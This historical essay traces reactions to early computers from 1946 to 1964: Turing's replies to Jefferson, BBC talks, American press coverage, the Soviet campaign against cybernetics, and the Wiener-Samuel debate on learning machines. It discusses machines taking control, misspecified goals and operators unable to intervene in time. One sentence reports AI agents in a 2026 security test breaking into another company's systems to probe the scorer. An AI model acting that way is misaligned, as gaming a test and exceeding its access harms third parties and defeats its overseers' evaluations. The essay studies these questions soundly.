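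Jefferson also made fun of Walter's invention. A toy tortoise that disliked bright lights, cold, damp and loud noises might fool the credulous, he said, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Cold, damp and loud noises had all featured in Walter's 1948 talk, so Jefferson was mocking the promised pet more than the machine Walter had built. The joke was fair as a comment on the advertising, but it didn't address the more interesting result, that a photocell, a switch and two motors were enough to make people think of an animal.

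Jefferson's lecture was sceptical and expressed little fear, but calls for caution followed within days. *The Times* reported the lecture on 10 June under the headline "No Mind For Mechanical Man", and the next day printed Turing's reply that "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". On 14 June it published a letter from a Catholic priest who cited *Erewhon*, Butler's novel about a people who destroy their machines. A *British Medical Journal* editorial of 25 June, introducing the text of the lecture, also cited the novel. Gonçalves reports that both the priest and the editorial urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research programme. The Manchester computer Turing was working on had a main memory of roughly a thousand units, about a millionth of what he later thought a convincing imitation of human conversation would need. The critics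 were therefore objecting to where the research might lead, and they seem to have had no effect on the work.

### Turing's paper of 1950

Turing replied at length in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", which the philosophy journal *Mind* published in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

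Gonçalves argues that Turing designed the imitation game to meet his critics. Turing had favoured chess as a test of machine intelligence since at least 1946. At a seminar in Manchester in October 1949, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because people could specify its rules. Conversation has no such rules, and Jefferson had singled out speech as the mark of human intelligence. Gonçalves suggests that even the idea of having a person compete with the machine comes from Jefferson, who had imagined a real tortoise exposing the artificial one. The dates fit this account, and Turing had marked the passage about the parrot in his copy of Jefferson's lecture.

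Turing used the game to answer Jefferson's demand for feeling. Nobody can inspect another person's thoughts and emotions, so applying the demand strictly would mean doubting that other people think. Examiners test a student's understanding of a poem by asking questions about it. Turing imagined a machine that could discuss its own sonnet in this way, and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss it as a parrot. On continuous quantities, he replied that a digital machine could imitate a continuous one closely enough to deceive the interrogator.

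The reply works well against the claim that machines could never show some kind of intelligent behaviour, because that claim rested on what the machines of 1949 could do. It is weaker against the claim that machines cannot feel. People assume that others have emotions partly because others have similar bodies and nervous systems, and a computer's good answers don't provide that evidence.

### Orders and predictions

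Hartree had strengthened his case in a 1949 book by quoting Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She said that the machine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. Three speakers in the 1951 BBC series discussed her remark. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) quotes them from the surviving transcripts.

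Hartree, who spoke first, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Max Newman, professor of mathematics at Manchester, likewise said that a computer obeys its instructions as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. But he added that even a program of moderate length can produce operations so complex that its author cannot predict their course, so he thought people should treat Lovelace's remark with "some reserve".

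In his 15 May talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing agreed that a machine can only do what people order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he saw "no need to suppose" that the people giving the orders know what the consequences will be.

A simple arithmetic example, not one of Turing's, illustrates the difference. A machine starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until the result is 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps, and the numbers climb as high as 9,232. The machine follows the rule exactly in both cases, yet few people who wrote the rule would guess that the two runs differ so much. They would have to run the program to find out, as Walter had to run his tortoise.

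Hartree's letter had been reassuring because it seemed to imply that a machine that only follows instructions can't surprise anyone. Turing agreed that machines only follow instructions, but showed that they can still surprise people. He was inclined to say that a machine had originated something when its program did something interesting that the programmer had not anticipated. That conclusion is more debatable, because a surprising answer may just reflect the limits of the programmer's arithmetic. Being unpredictable also doesn't make a machine dangerous, since the Manchester computer could print an unexpected number but could not act on it.

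### Turing on machines taking control

In his talk, Turing also discussed people who dislike the idea of thinking machines because they wonder what would become of them. He accepted that people might keep control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared the danger with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humans.

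He gave a longer account in a lecture at about the same time for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. Turing's heresy in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was to deny the commonplace that "You cannot make a machine to think for you." He proposed starting with a comparatively simple machine and letting it learn from a suitable range of experience, which he called education. He warned against arranging the lessons so that they merely built a structure the teacher had already planned, which he considered cheating, almost like putting a man inside the machine.

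Turing then asked what would happen if this succeeded. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, though he thought they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

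Oxford University Press's article treats these remarks as satire on the alarmists, citing the pig, the rat and the mention of Butler as signs of irony. It also notes that Turing called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote". In the same sentence of the BBC talk, however, he said that it was not astronomically remote and "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". He was probably teasing his audience and also meant the possibility seriously. His reasons for expecting machines to outstrip people, at least, would also fit a serious argument.

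The last step of the argument is the weakest. A machine much cleverer than its makers might not wish to govern them, and it would need some means of doing so. Turing supplied neither a motive nor a means, relying on Butler for that part. He also didn't call for restraint. In Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC discussion with Newman and Jefferson that January, Newman asked when a machine might stand a chance in the imitation game with no questions barred. Turing said at least a hundred years. This was longer than his 1950 forecast, but that was for an easier, five-minute game, so the two don't conflict.

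### Where the alarm lay

The BBC broadcast 24 talks about computers, cybernetics and artificial intelligence between 1946 and the end of 1956, not counting repeats. Jones finds no suggestion of anxiety in Darwin's 1946 talk, but repeated assurances from the mathematicians and physicists who came later. In 1950 the physicist Donald MacKay explained how a computer stores numbers and told listeners that "its opinions are not its own". Jones objects that such explanations proved little, because a computer's basic operations are simple but nobody knew whether the brain's were any less so. The zoologist J. Z. Young was comfortable comparing the two, and said in his lectures in the autumn of 1950 that recent calculating machines came close to making the decisions by which an octopus steers towards a crab and away from a shark.

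Jones knows of only one speaker who raised the social effects of the new machines, Wiener in April 1951. This is right if "social effects" means wages and ownership, but Turing's talk two weeks later considered the prospect of machines surpassing people. The BBC had also broadcast Mountbatten's speech live on its service for the forces, and the Home Service later stayed on air past its usual closing time to play the recording. Jones's list of talks begins with Darwin's, nine days after Mountbatten's speech, so listeners could have heard about a possible disaster before they heard any of the assurances.

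Among the experts, Wiener gave specific warnings, Mountbatten gave a vague one, and Turing made a forecast that he found more interesting than frightening. The people in charge of the machines were mostly calm. The strongest fear in print came from newspapers, and the demands that scientists keep their distance came from a priest and a medical journal.

Much less evidence survives of what the wider public felt. The speakers who gave assurances may have been answering headlines rather than widespread worry, much as the scientists of 1927 may have overestimated support for the Bishop of Ripon. The assurances also reached few people, because most of the talks went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual service, where a typical broadcast had an audience of around 90,000.

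Jones found only one review of any of the five talks of 1951. Martin Armstrong, writing in the BBC's magazine *The Listener*, disliked Turing's idea of a thinking machine, "not, however, because it frightens me" but because he thought it misused words. Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster at Harrow and later a leading theorist of programming, wrote Turing a four-page letter about teaching machines to think. At the Festival of Britain that summer, the electronics firm Ferranti showed a computer that played visitors at Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing up to three counters from a set of 13. The exhibit attracted a great deal of interest.

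## Giant brains in the American press, and the Soviet attack on cybernetics

American papers had been writing about ENIAC for eight months when Mountbatten told his guests at the Savoy about it. The Moore School of Engineering in Philadelphia showed the machine to reporters in February 1946, and *The New York Times* called it an "electronic speed marvel". In a 1993 study of the coverage, C. Dianne Martin found that the *Washington News* had called it an "electronic super-brain" and the *Los Alamos Times* "a mathematical Frankenstein". In the summer of 1946, *Mechanix Illustrated* printed a picture of ENIAC laid over a drawing of a human brain.

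In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, an actuary who had worked with Harvard's computers, published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, which helped journalists compare computers to brains. *‘The Robots are Coming!’* (Atkinson, 2017) quotes from its chapter on the future, in which Berkeley expected computers to run factories, forecast the weather and take dictation. Many of his forecasts came true. He also asked, "How shall we control these automatic machines, these robots, these Frankensteins?", and wondered what people would have left to do for a living.

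### *Time* and *The Saturday Evening Post* in 1950

On 23 January 1950, *Time* put Harvard's newest computer, the Mark III, on its cover with the line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Less than four weeks later, *The Saturday Evening Post* published John Kobler's article *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950). Kobler ranked "robots", his word for room-sized calculating machines, above nuclear fission in their power for good or evil. He added that they "merely count and measure", and most of his examples fit that description. To multiply 268 by 64, for instance, some machines added 268 four times to get 1,072 and six times to get 1,608, moved the second result one place to the left, and added the two to get 17,152.

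The machines were useful because they did this quickly. The Air Force wanted to know how fast a new bomber should fly to save fuel, for every practical combination of height, load and working engines. A Harvard mathematician spent two days preparing 100 items of data and putting them on punched tape, and the Mark II then produced 7,920 results in 36 hours. With pencil and paper, he would have had to work around the clock for a month. The machines also made many mistakes. The longest run without one was about two days, and a moth once got into the Mark II and spoiled its calculations.

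Kobler took his fears from Wiener, including the fear that machines could go insane. Wiener argued that an anxious memory can spread through a disturbed person's whole brain until the person can think of nothing else, and that a stray electrical impulse can circulate through a computer similarly. Engineers then disconnected part of the machine or cleared its circuits with a strong current, as doctors cut out part of a patient's brain or gave electric shocks. But a calculator with this fault could do nothing worse than print wrong figures or none at all.

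Wiener's other fear was that greedy individuals or governments might use properly working computers to rig markets, wreck businesses and curtail liberties, efficiently enough, in Kobler's words, "to make a Hitler, Mussolini or Stalin blush". Kobler also quoted the warning from *Cybernetics* that the average person would have nothing left to sell.

The builders disagreed. Howard Aiken, who ran the Harvard laboratory, said that computers "can't think any more than a stone". Thomas J. Watson, president of International Business Machines (IBM), said that no machine could replace scientists and that his company's computer only gave them more time for creative thinking. Kobler reported that the builders expected computers to create hundreds of thousands of jobs, as the industrial revolution eventually had.

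These replies missed much of what worried Wiener. Steam shovels had taken work from labourers without being able to think, and an obedient machine would also suit a tyrant. The claim about jobs did address his argument, but the builders' only evidence was the industrial revolution, which Wiener had used as evidence for the opposite.

The people who worked with computers didn't always follow the official line. Aiken told Kobler that the ultimate goal of calculating machines was to design other machines. The staff who looked after IBM's largest calculator patted it when it ran well, scolded it when it faltered and thought it had a temperament. Kobler could be unreliable. He wrote that an analysis of how pilots dodge had been built into anti-aircraft equipment and had greatly improved its predictions, but Wiener's predictor never went into service.

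### Computers on television

The headlines changed little over the next few years. Atkinson found a 1953 article describing a "horde of mechanical men" invading civilisation, and a 1955 *Time* report that computers gave one man the calculating ability of 25,000 trained mathematicians.

At the same time, television producers made the machines seem friendlier and more human. In December 1951 the Navy's Whirlwind computer displayed a greeting to the presenter Edward Murrow by name on its screen. CBS arranged for the UNIVAC computer to forecast the presidential election of November 1952 from the early returns. Sig Mickelson, the network's head of news, recalled that they decided to "humanise" it because viewers might not be ready for too much high technology. The presenter spoke to a teletype machine, since the computer was in Philadelphia. He asked UNIVAC for a prediction and called it impolite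 when it failed to answer.

At 8.30 that evening, with about 5 per cent of the vote known, UNIVAC forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower. The forecasters had expected his opponent to win narrowly, so the engineers assumed that the machine had made a mistake, and CBS held the forecast back for two hours. The forecast was within four electoral votes of the result. UNIVAC had applied a formula that people had written to the early returns, while the experts relied on what they had believed the day before, but a viewer who heard the story could easily conclude that the machine had known better than the experts.

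In October 1960 CBS broadcast a programme, "The Thinking Machine", which included short Westerns written by a computer at MIT. Douglas Ross and his colleagues gave the computer a sheriff, a robber, some stolen money, a bottle of whiskey and a branching set of possible events. The program used fixed probabilities to decide what happened at each branch, such as whether the sheriff saw the robber, whether he fired and whether he hit. Every drink made a character a little less likely to act sensibly. In one version the robber won, and in another the sheriff put his gun in the robber's holster.

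A company's press release, which Atkinson reprints, credited the computer with "a note of originality". In the same release, Ross stressed that people had to tell the computer how to be intelligent, and said the chances of an electronic Euripides were negligible. Ross's description fits the program much better, but the network had chosen the other description for its title.

### The industry's campaign

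The manufacturers, meanwhile, wanted people to stop thinking of computers as brains. Charles Yood, a historian who came across boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases on the subject in IBM's archives, explains in Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* that the idea of a giant brain had made people anxious about computers. The business-machine industry launched a full-scale publicity campaign, which included testimony before Congress, against the belief that electronic brains destroyed jobs. It presented the computer as Watson had described it to Kobler, as a tool that follows its operators' instructions and saves them time.

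The campaign was difficult partly because of how the industry sold its machines. Salesmen promised managers rapid gains in office productivity, which office workers took to mean job cuts. Before buying a computer, a company typically sent in methods engineers to study how people worked and which tasks a machine could take over. Workers who had just described the dullest parts of their jobs to these engineers did not believe managers who promised that nobody would lose their job.

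Cartoonists and film-makers joked about this. In one cartoon, an executive looks tearfully at a computer button that does his first job at the firm. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), an engineer assures the head of a television network's research department that his computer will only help her. The computer then dismisses her, her staff, the head of the network and the engineer, even though he isn't on the payroll.

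Few such dismissals happened. Yood cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies, in which only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by the arrival of a large computer were laid off. He thinks the number is a bit misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed. If two of the ten clerks in a payroll office leave to marry and the company doesn't replace them, it has cut a fifth of the jobs without laying anyone off. The computers of the 1950s also mostly did simple work such as payroll, so their record is weak evidence about what more capable machines would do.

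### Lee's survey and Martin's study

Robert S. Lee used 3,000 personal interviews, usually dated to 1963, to study what the public itself thought of computers. He reported that people were uneasy about the computer's supposed ability to think. Datamation, a computer trade magazine, published his article "The Computer's Public Image" in December 1966, and an academic version followed in 1970.

Lee presented people with statements and recorded how far they agreed with each. *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), by the Australian researchers Noble and O'Connor, reused some of these statements alongside others from a later study. The paper did not mark which were Lee's, but the ones about "electronic brain machines" and the "man-in-space" program sound like the early 1960s. The list also included statements that these machines can make important decisions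 better than people, that they will free people for more interesting work, and that with them the individual will not count for very much.

Lee found two attitudes in the answers. One was that the computer is a useful tool that serves human purposes, and the other was that it is an "awesome thinking machine" that acts more or less on its own. The two were independent, so how strongly someone held one did not predict how strongly they held the other, and the same person could hold both.

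The manufacturers hoped their campaign would stop people from seeing the computer as a brain by teaching them to see it as a tool, but many people could apparently see it as both. Lee's result doesn't prove that the campaign failed, since he did not compare people's opinions before and after it.

Alarm is also hard to measure from these attitudes. They show which answers went together but not how many people were frightened, and a person can be in awe of a machine without fearing it. A single round of interviews can't show whether unease had grown since 1946 or whether newspapers had caused it. Some people may have agreed with a statement about thinking machines that they had never considered before the interview.

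Noble and O'Connor report that a later study of Australian students, published in 1983, found mainly fear that computers would take jobs, treat people inhumanly, prove unreliable and gain power over individuals' lives. In Lee's survey, the main attitude had been that computers were a useful tool. Noble and O'Connor's own survey drew 271 usable responses from users of a university library's new computer catalogue. Almost 96 per cent accepted the catalogue, but many of the same respondents distrusted computers in general. People's readiness to use computers is therefore not good evidence that they had stopped worrying about them.

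Martin combined opinion polls with a study of newspapers. She concluded that from the 1950s to the early 1960s a large part of the public saw computers as unlimited, mysterious and frightening brains. She blamed journalists for using misleading metaphors and exaggerating what the machines could do. In her account, computer scientists tried to correct them, and the belief weakened in the early 1970s as more people encountered computers at work.

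*Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between 1950 and 1975, disputes how Martin divides the blame. A close reading of about 100 articles from each magazine found many researchers who compared computers to brains themselves. Grey Walter suggested in 1950 that the engineers who designed the great computers had copied their own brains without realising it. Berkeley's book and Wiener's remarks to Kobler support this criticism. But it doesn't clear the journalists, because the two magazines were mainly for scientists and engineers, and most people would have met the idea in a newspaper. Neither study can show how seriously newspaper readers took it.

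### Boris Agapov and the campaign against cybernetics

Soviet journalists were looking for American follies to write about in 1950, and they found one in the *Time* cover. That May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, published a scornful article about the American fascination with thinking machines. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), the historian Slava Gerovitch judges from the article's content that Agapov knew nothing about cybernetics beyond that issue of *Time*, and possibly little beyond the cover. Agapov wrote that capitalists had a "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots. He mocked businessmen for loving information the way American patients loved patented pills.

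Other writers took the article as a signal from the authorities. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii published two attacks and called cybernetics a "modish pseudo-theory". Wiener had meant his remark about the devaluation of the human brain as a criticism of a society based on buying and selling. Iaroshevskii quoted it as if it expressed a wish, and claimed that people who thought like this wanted to exterminate a large part of humanity. He had not read Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which would have been hard to get because Soviet libraries had withdrawn it after Agapov's article.

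Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, sorts the Soviet accusations against cybernetics by the labels the critics used. They called it "mechanistic" because it supposedly reduced life and society to mechanical processes. They called it "idealistic", a serious charge in a state with an official materialist philosophy, because Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy. They also called it "reactionary" for aiming to replace workers with machines, and "imperialistic" for helping the Western military build automatic weapons.

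The first two charges conflict, since one accuses Wiener of seeing nothing but mechanism and the other of believing in things that aren't material. They did raise a real question about how far a brain resembles a computer, but Jefferson had argued it far better in 1949. The other two charges resemble Wiener's own warnings. He had written to Reuther about factories without employees and had refused to help a missile builder, but his Soviet critics either didn't know this or ignored it.

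The campaign is poor evidence that Soviet citizens feared machines. Several journalists, philosophers and psychologists ran it because they considered it their duty, and Gerovitch shows in *Nautilus* that they borrowed from one another's articles.

### Why the military went on building computers

The critics attacked cybernetics but called the computer a "real scientific and technical achievement" and approved of its use for calculation and automation. According to Kobler, *Pravda* had recently named atomic energy and computing machinery as the top two priorities of Soviet research.

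The Soviet Union needed computers because it was trying to catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles and to build a defence against missiles, and all three programmes required enormous amounts of calculation. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the government secretly ordered two large computers from rival organisations, the BESM from the Academy of Sciences and the Strela from a ministry. In Kiev, a small group under the engineer Sergei Lebedev finished a more modest machine, the MESM, in December 1951, and mathematicians working for the weapons programmes travelled from Moscow to use it.

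Gerovitch describes Soviet computer specialists as caught between two slogans about Western science, "overtake and surpass" and "criticize and destroy". They followed both by separating the machine from the philosophy. In a secret 1952 report, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh dismissed Western comparisons between computers and the human brain as "totally absurd". They then noted that the Americans had 11 large computers running and 10 more under construction, while the Soviet Union had none running and three under construction, and called for urgent measures.

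The specialists also chose their terms carefully. They wrote "data" instead of "information" and "storage" instead of "memory". One scientist explained that "storage" meant the same as "memory" but left no room for Wiener's analogies. A colleague advised Lebedev to avoid "logical operations" because logic was a matter for philosophers. When Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared in Russian, its editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission".

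So engineers in both countries came to describe the computer as only a calculating tool. The Americans wanted to reassure workers and customers, while the Soviets wanted to avoid political trouble. In the Soviet Union this also limited what people did with computers, because specialists played down uses in biology, sociology and economics.

It is hard to say how much the campaign harmed Soviet science, because the military would have taken most of the computer time anyway. In 1955 a commission recommended that at least 20 per cent of the time at the Academy's computing centre go to unclassified science, but its members were leading defence researchers and often divided the time among themselves. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked there in the mid-1950s, remembered the nuclear weapons researchers using the BESM by day and the rocket designers by night, with perhaps five minutes left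 for astronomy. Gerovitch thinks secrecy kept civilians away from computers even more effectively than ideology did. The censors refused to pass the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, although its author had taken everything from published sources.

### The reversal of 1955

Stalin died in March 1953, and five months later the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device. Scientists who had worked for the military now had the standing to answer the ideologists. In August 1955 three of them, Sergei Sobolev, Anatolii Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov, published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in *Problems of Philosophy*, a journal that had printed some of the attacks. Sobolev had been the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme. All three had read Wiener in the closed sections of military libraries.

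They presented cybernetics as three technical subjects, the theories of information, electronic computers and automatic control. According to Gerovitch in Nautilus, they argued that it worked and must therefore be correct, without trying to reconcile it with the official philosophy. The argument is weak, since a missile guided by feedback can hit its target whether or not a brain is a kind of computer. But it was awkward to attack when it came from people who had helped to arm the country.

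The three authors defended the science but kept one of the old accusations against the kind of coverage that had provoked Agapov. They wrote that reactionary journalists abroad were exaggerating the prospects of automation on capitalists' orders, to make workers feel inferior and replaceable and so fight less hard against exploitation.

By 1961 the Communist Party's programme listed cybernetics among the things needed to build communism, and the Soviet press was calling computers "machines of communism". Researchers proposed a national network that would link every Soviet enterprise and optimise the whole economy. American officials were now alarmed. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a special assistant to President Kennedy, wrote that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 self-teaching computers might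 be managing whole groups of Soviet industries.

The Soviet industrial ministries didn't want to share information or power, so each built its own computer system, incompatible with the others. The machines produced paper faster than anyone could use it. The number of documents passing through the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or some 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to get approval to make an ordinary flat iron.

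## The dispute between Wiener and Arthur Samuel over machines that learn

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers and showed it on American television on 24 February 1956. It was a learning machine, one that changes its own rules for making choices based on past results. Howard Aiken had said that a computer could think no more than a stone could, which was a fair description of a machine that multiplied numbers but fitted less well a program that improved with practice. Samuel still believed, much as Aiken did, that machines only carry out instructions. Wiener took the program as a warning, and the two men argued about it in the journal *Science* in 1960.

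### How the checkers program learned

In theory, a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. But in a *Fortune* article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) puts the number of possible choices at 10⁴⁰, too many for the fastest computer to examine in the age of the universe. Samuel's program therefore looked only a few moves ahead. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. Then it scored each position where it stopped.

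Suppose that, depending on the opponent's reply, one move leads to a position worth 5 or −3, and a second move leads to a position worth 2 or 1. The program picks the second move, because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply that leads to −3.

The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how many pieces the program was ahead and how freely it could move (its mobility). In an invented example, a piece has a weight of 1.0 and a point of mobility has a weight of 0.2. A move that gains one piece then adds 1.0 to the score, and a move that gains four points of mobility adds 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the program plays the first move.

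Samuel gave the program two ways to learn. One was to store positions together with the scores it had calculated for them by looking ahead. When a later search ended on a stored position, the program used the stored score, which already took further moves into account. A three-move search that ended on the result of an earlier three-move search therefore in effect covered six moves.

The other was to change the weights. The program scored the position on the board directly, compared the result with the score it got by looking ahead, and treated the second as the better estimate. It then adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. Suppose that after many games the weights have become 0.6 for a piece and 0.3 for mobility. Now A scores 0.6 and B scores 1.2, so the program passes up the piece and plays B. Samuel wrote the rule for changing the weights, but neither he nor anyone else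 chose B. (In the real program he kept the weight for pieces fixed and let the others change. Only the ratio matters, since weights of 1.0 and 0.5 would rank the two moves in the same order.)

### How well it played

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly beat the person who wrote it. It was clumsy at finishing off an opponent because it used the same strategy when the board was nearly empty as when it was full.

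Beating Samuel at checkers did not take great skill, since by his own account he was not an expert. A page on the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an assessment by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later wrote a much stronger program called Chinook. In 1962 Samuel's program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM described him as one of the country's foremost players, but he had not yet won even his state championship. According to Chinook's analysis, the game was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, a beginner's mistake that gave away a king. The program later made a serious mistake too, which Nealey missed. He won the rematch, played by postcard, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship.

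Many people nevertheless came to believe that computers had solved checkers. In 1992, when Schaeffer asked a Canadian research council why it had rejected his funding request, an official first asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before. Wiener made a milder version of the same mistake when he wrote that, with a little more work on the endgame, the program might approach master level. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, because it concerns what could happen if people used the same methods for more serious work.

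### Wiener's paper of May 1960

Wiener gave his paper as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, to a committee on science and human welfare, and *Science* published it on 6 May 1960. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He entirely rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. People concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and they used it to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would take control.

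A machine doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to outdo them at a task, because within a limited range it works much faster and more precisely. People may be able, in principle, to understand everything it does, but perhaps not until long after the task is finished, when criticism is no longer useful, just as a driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work.

Wiener argued that an operator needs information as well as a switch to stop a machine in time, since human action also depends on feedback. He gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they give him no sense of his position. Similarly, an operator who can't follow what a machine is doing won't know when to turn it off. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere in time, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they have put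 into the machine is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's first industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Suppose it makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. After 180 days the owner has 7.2 million unsold bottles and may be bankrupt, even though the machine has kept production high, as instructed. The example illustrates the danger of a badly chosen purpose better than the danger of speed, because the owner would have had six months to notice that he was making more bottles than he sold.

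Speed matters much more in Wiener's example of nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to control weapons launches. Such a machine couldn't be trained on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and the rules for winning the game would stand in for what the country wanted. If a game awarded three points for each enemy missile site destroyed and deducted one for each city lost, a strategy that destroyed four sites and lost ten cities would win by two points. No general would want that result, but a program that learned only from the score would rank it above a draw. Wiener called this a victory "on points" that sacrificed national survival.

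Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help him and completely subservient, but Wiener thought these qualities were incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek philosophers had often dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them. He wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines came to work at a higher level.

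The comparison of machines to slaves is the weakest part of the paper. The Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, but a machine can become more capable without acquiring wishes, as the checkers program did. The slave paradox is more convincing as a point about dependence, because an owner who cannot follow his slave's reasoning has to take his advice on trust, whether or not the slave wants power.

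Wiener asked scientists to imagine where the full use of their new powers might lead, and to give up the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use them, the better. He didn't ask anyone to stop building learning machines, and he expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thought for a long time.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply, which he called a refutation, appeared in *Science* on 16 September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It doesn't work by magic, it has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction it puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it appears to have are those its programmer specified, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise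 must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel was therefore defending almost exactly the belief Wiener had set out to reject. He also knew far more than Wiener about the program they were discussing. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for social scientists, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

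But most of Wiener's argument doesn't need a machine with a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what he told it to. The war program loses ten cities because its programmers made points the goal. (In 2026, AI agents taking a security test broke into another company's systems, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked.) Wiener's examples require a machine that always obeys, so proving that it has no will doesn't make them less likely. Samuel's objection counts against the slave paradox if the paradox means that capable machines will come to want something for themselves.

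The other half of the refutation depends on what "put in" means. Samuel was right if it means that the program, its data and its opponents' moves determine everything the machine does, and Wiener had no need to deny that. But the checkers program is a counterexample if "put in" means that a person foresaw or wanted everything the machine does. In the invented case, Samuel's rules lead to move B, but he could not have known that without doing the same calculations. In 1951, Turing had already drawn this distinction between giving a machine orders and knowing their consequences.

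Samuel concedes most of this with his phrase "subsidiary intentions". A preference for mobility over pieces is a subsidiary intention, since it follows from the goal of winning and the rule for adjusting weights. Losing ten cities to destroy four missile sites would be one too. Samuel tried to reassure readers that such intentions derive from the programmer's, but the programmer might still disapprove of them.

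Samuel's choice between magic and mechanical people was also too narrow. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, artificial intelligence researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, came close to accepting that people are mechanical. Burck reports their view that genes program a person at birth and that people are no more or less determinate than computers. Wiener didn't have to take either side, because a badly chosen goal is dangerous whether or not human will is an illusion.

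Samuel's argument about responsibility was stronger. If a war program wins on points and destroys the country, the blame lies with the people who wrote the scoring rules and connected the program to the missiles. He could also have made a practical argument that Wiener's danger requires a wrong purpose, a machine with the power to act on it, and too little time for anyone to intervene. A checkers program that learns a bad strategy only loses at checkers, and its programmer can look at the weights and start again. When Wiener wrote that such machines "most definitely escape" from their maker's completely effective control, he treated losing a game to a machine as if it were losing control of the machine.

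### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener returned to the dispute in *God and Golem, Inc.* (Wiener, 1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. He granted that, in one sense, a designer builds all of a learning machine's unexpected intelligence into it. But he denied that the designer must have foreseen all of its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no trouble beating his own program, yet after a day or so of training it beat him fairly consistently for a considerable time.

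This doesn't quite follow, because a person may know precisely how a machine plays and still lose to it if he can't do the calculations fast enough. Samuel himself told Burck that the program won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed, with an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. But if Samuel couldn't work out in time what his program would do next, that supports Wiener's point that understanding can come too late, even if it doesn't prove that the program was original.

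Wiener added that Samuel could again beat the program after more instruction and practice, but *Fortune* reported in October 1964 that the program "now consistently beats him". The program may have improved in the meantime, or one of the accounts may be out of date.

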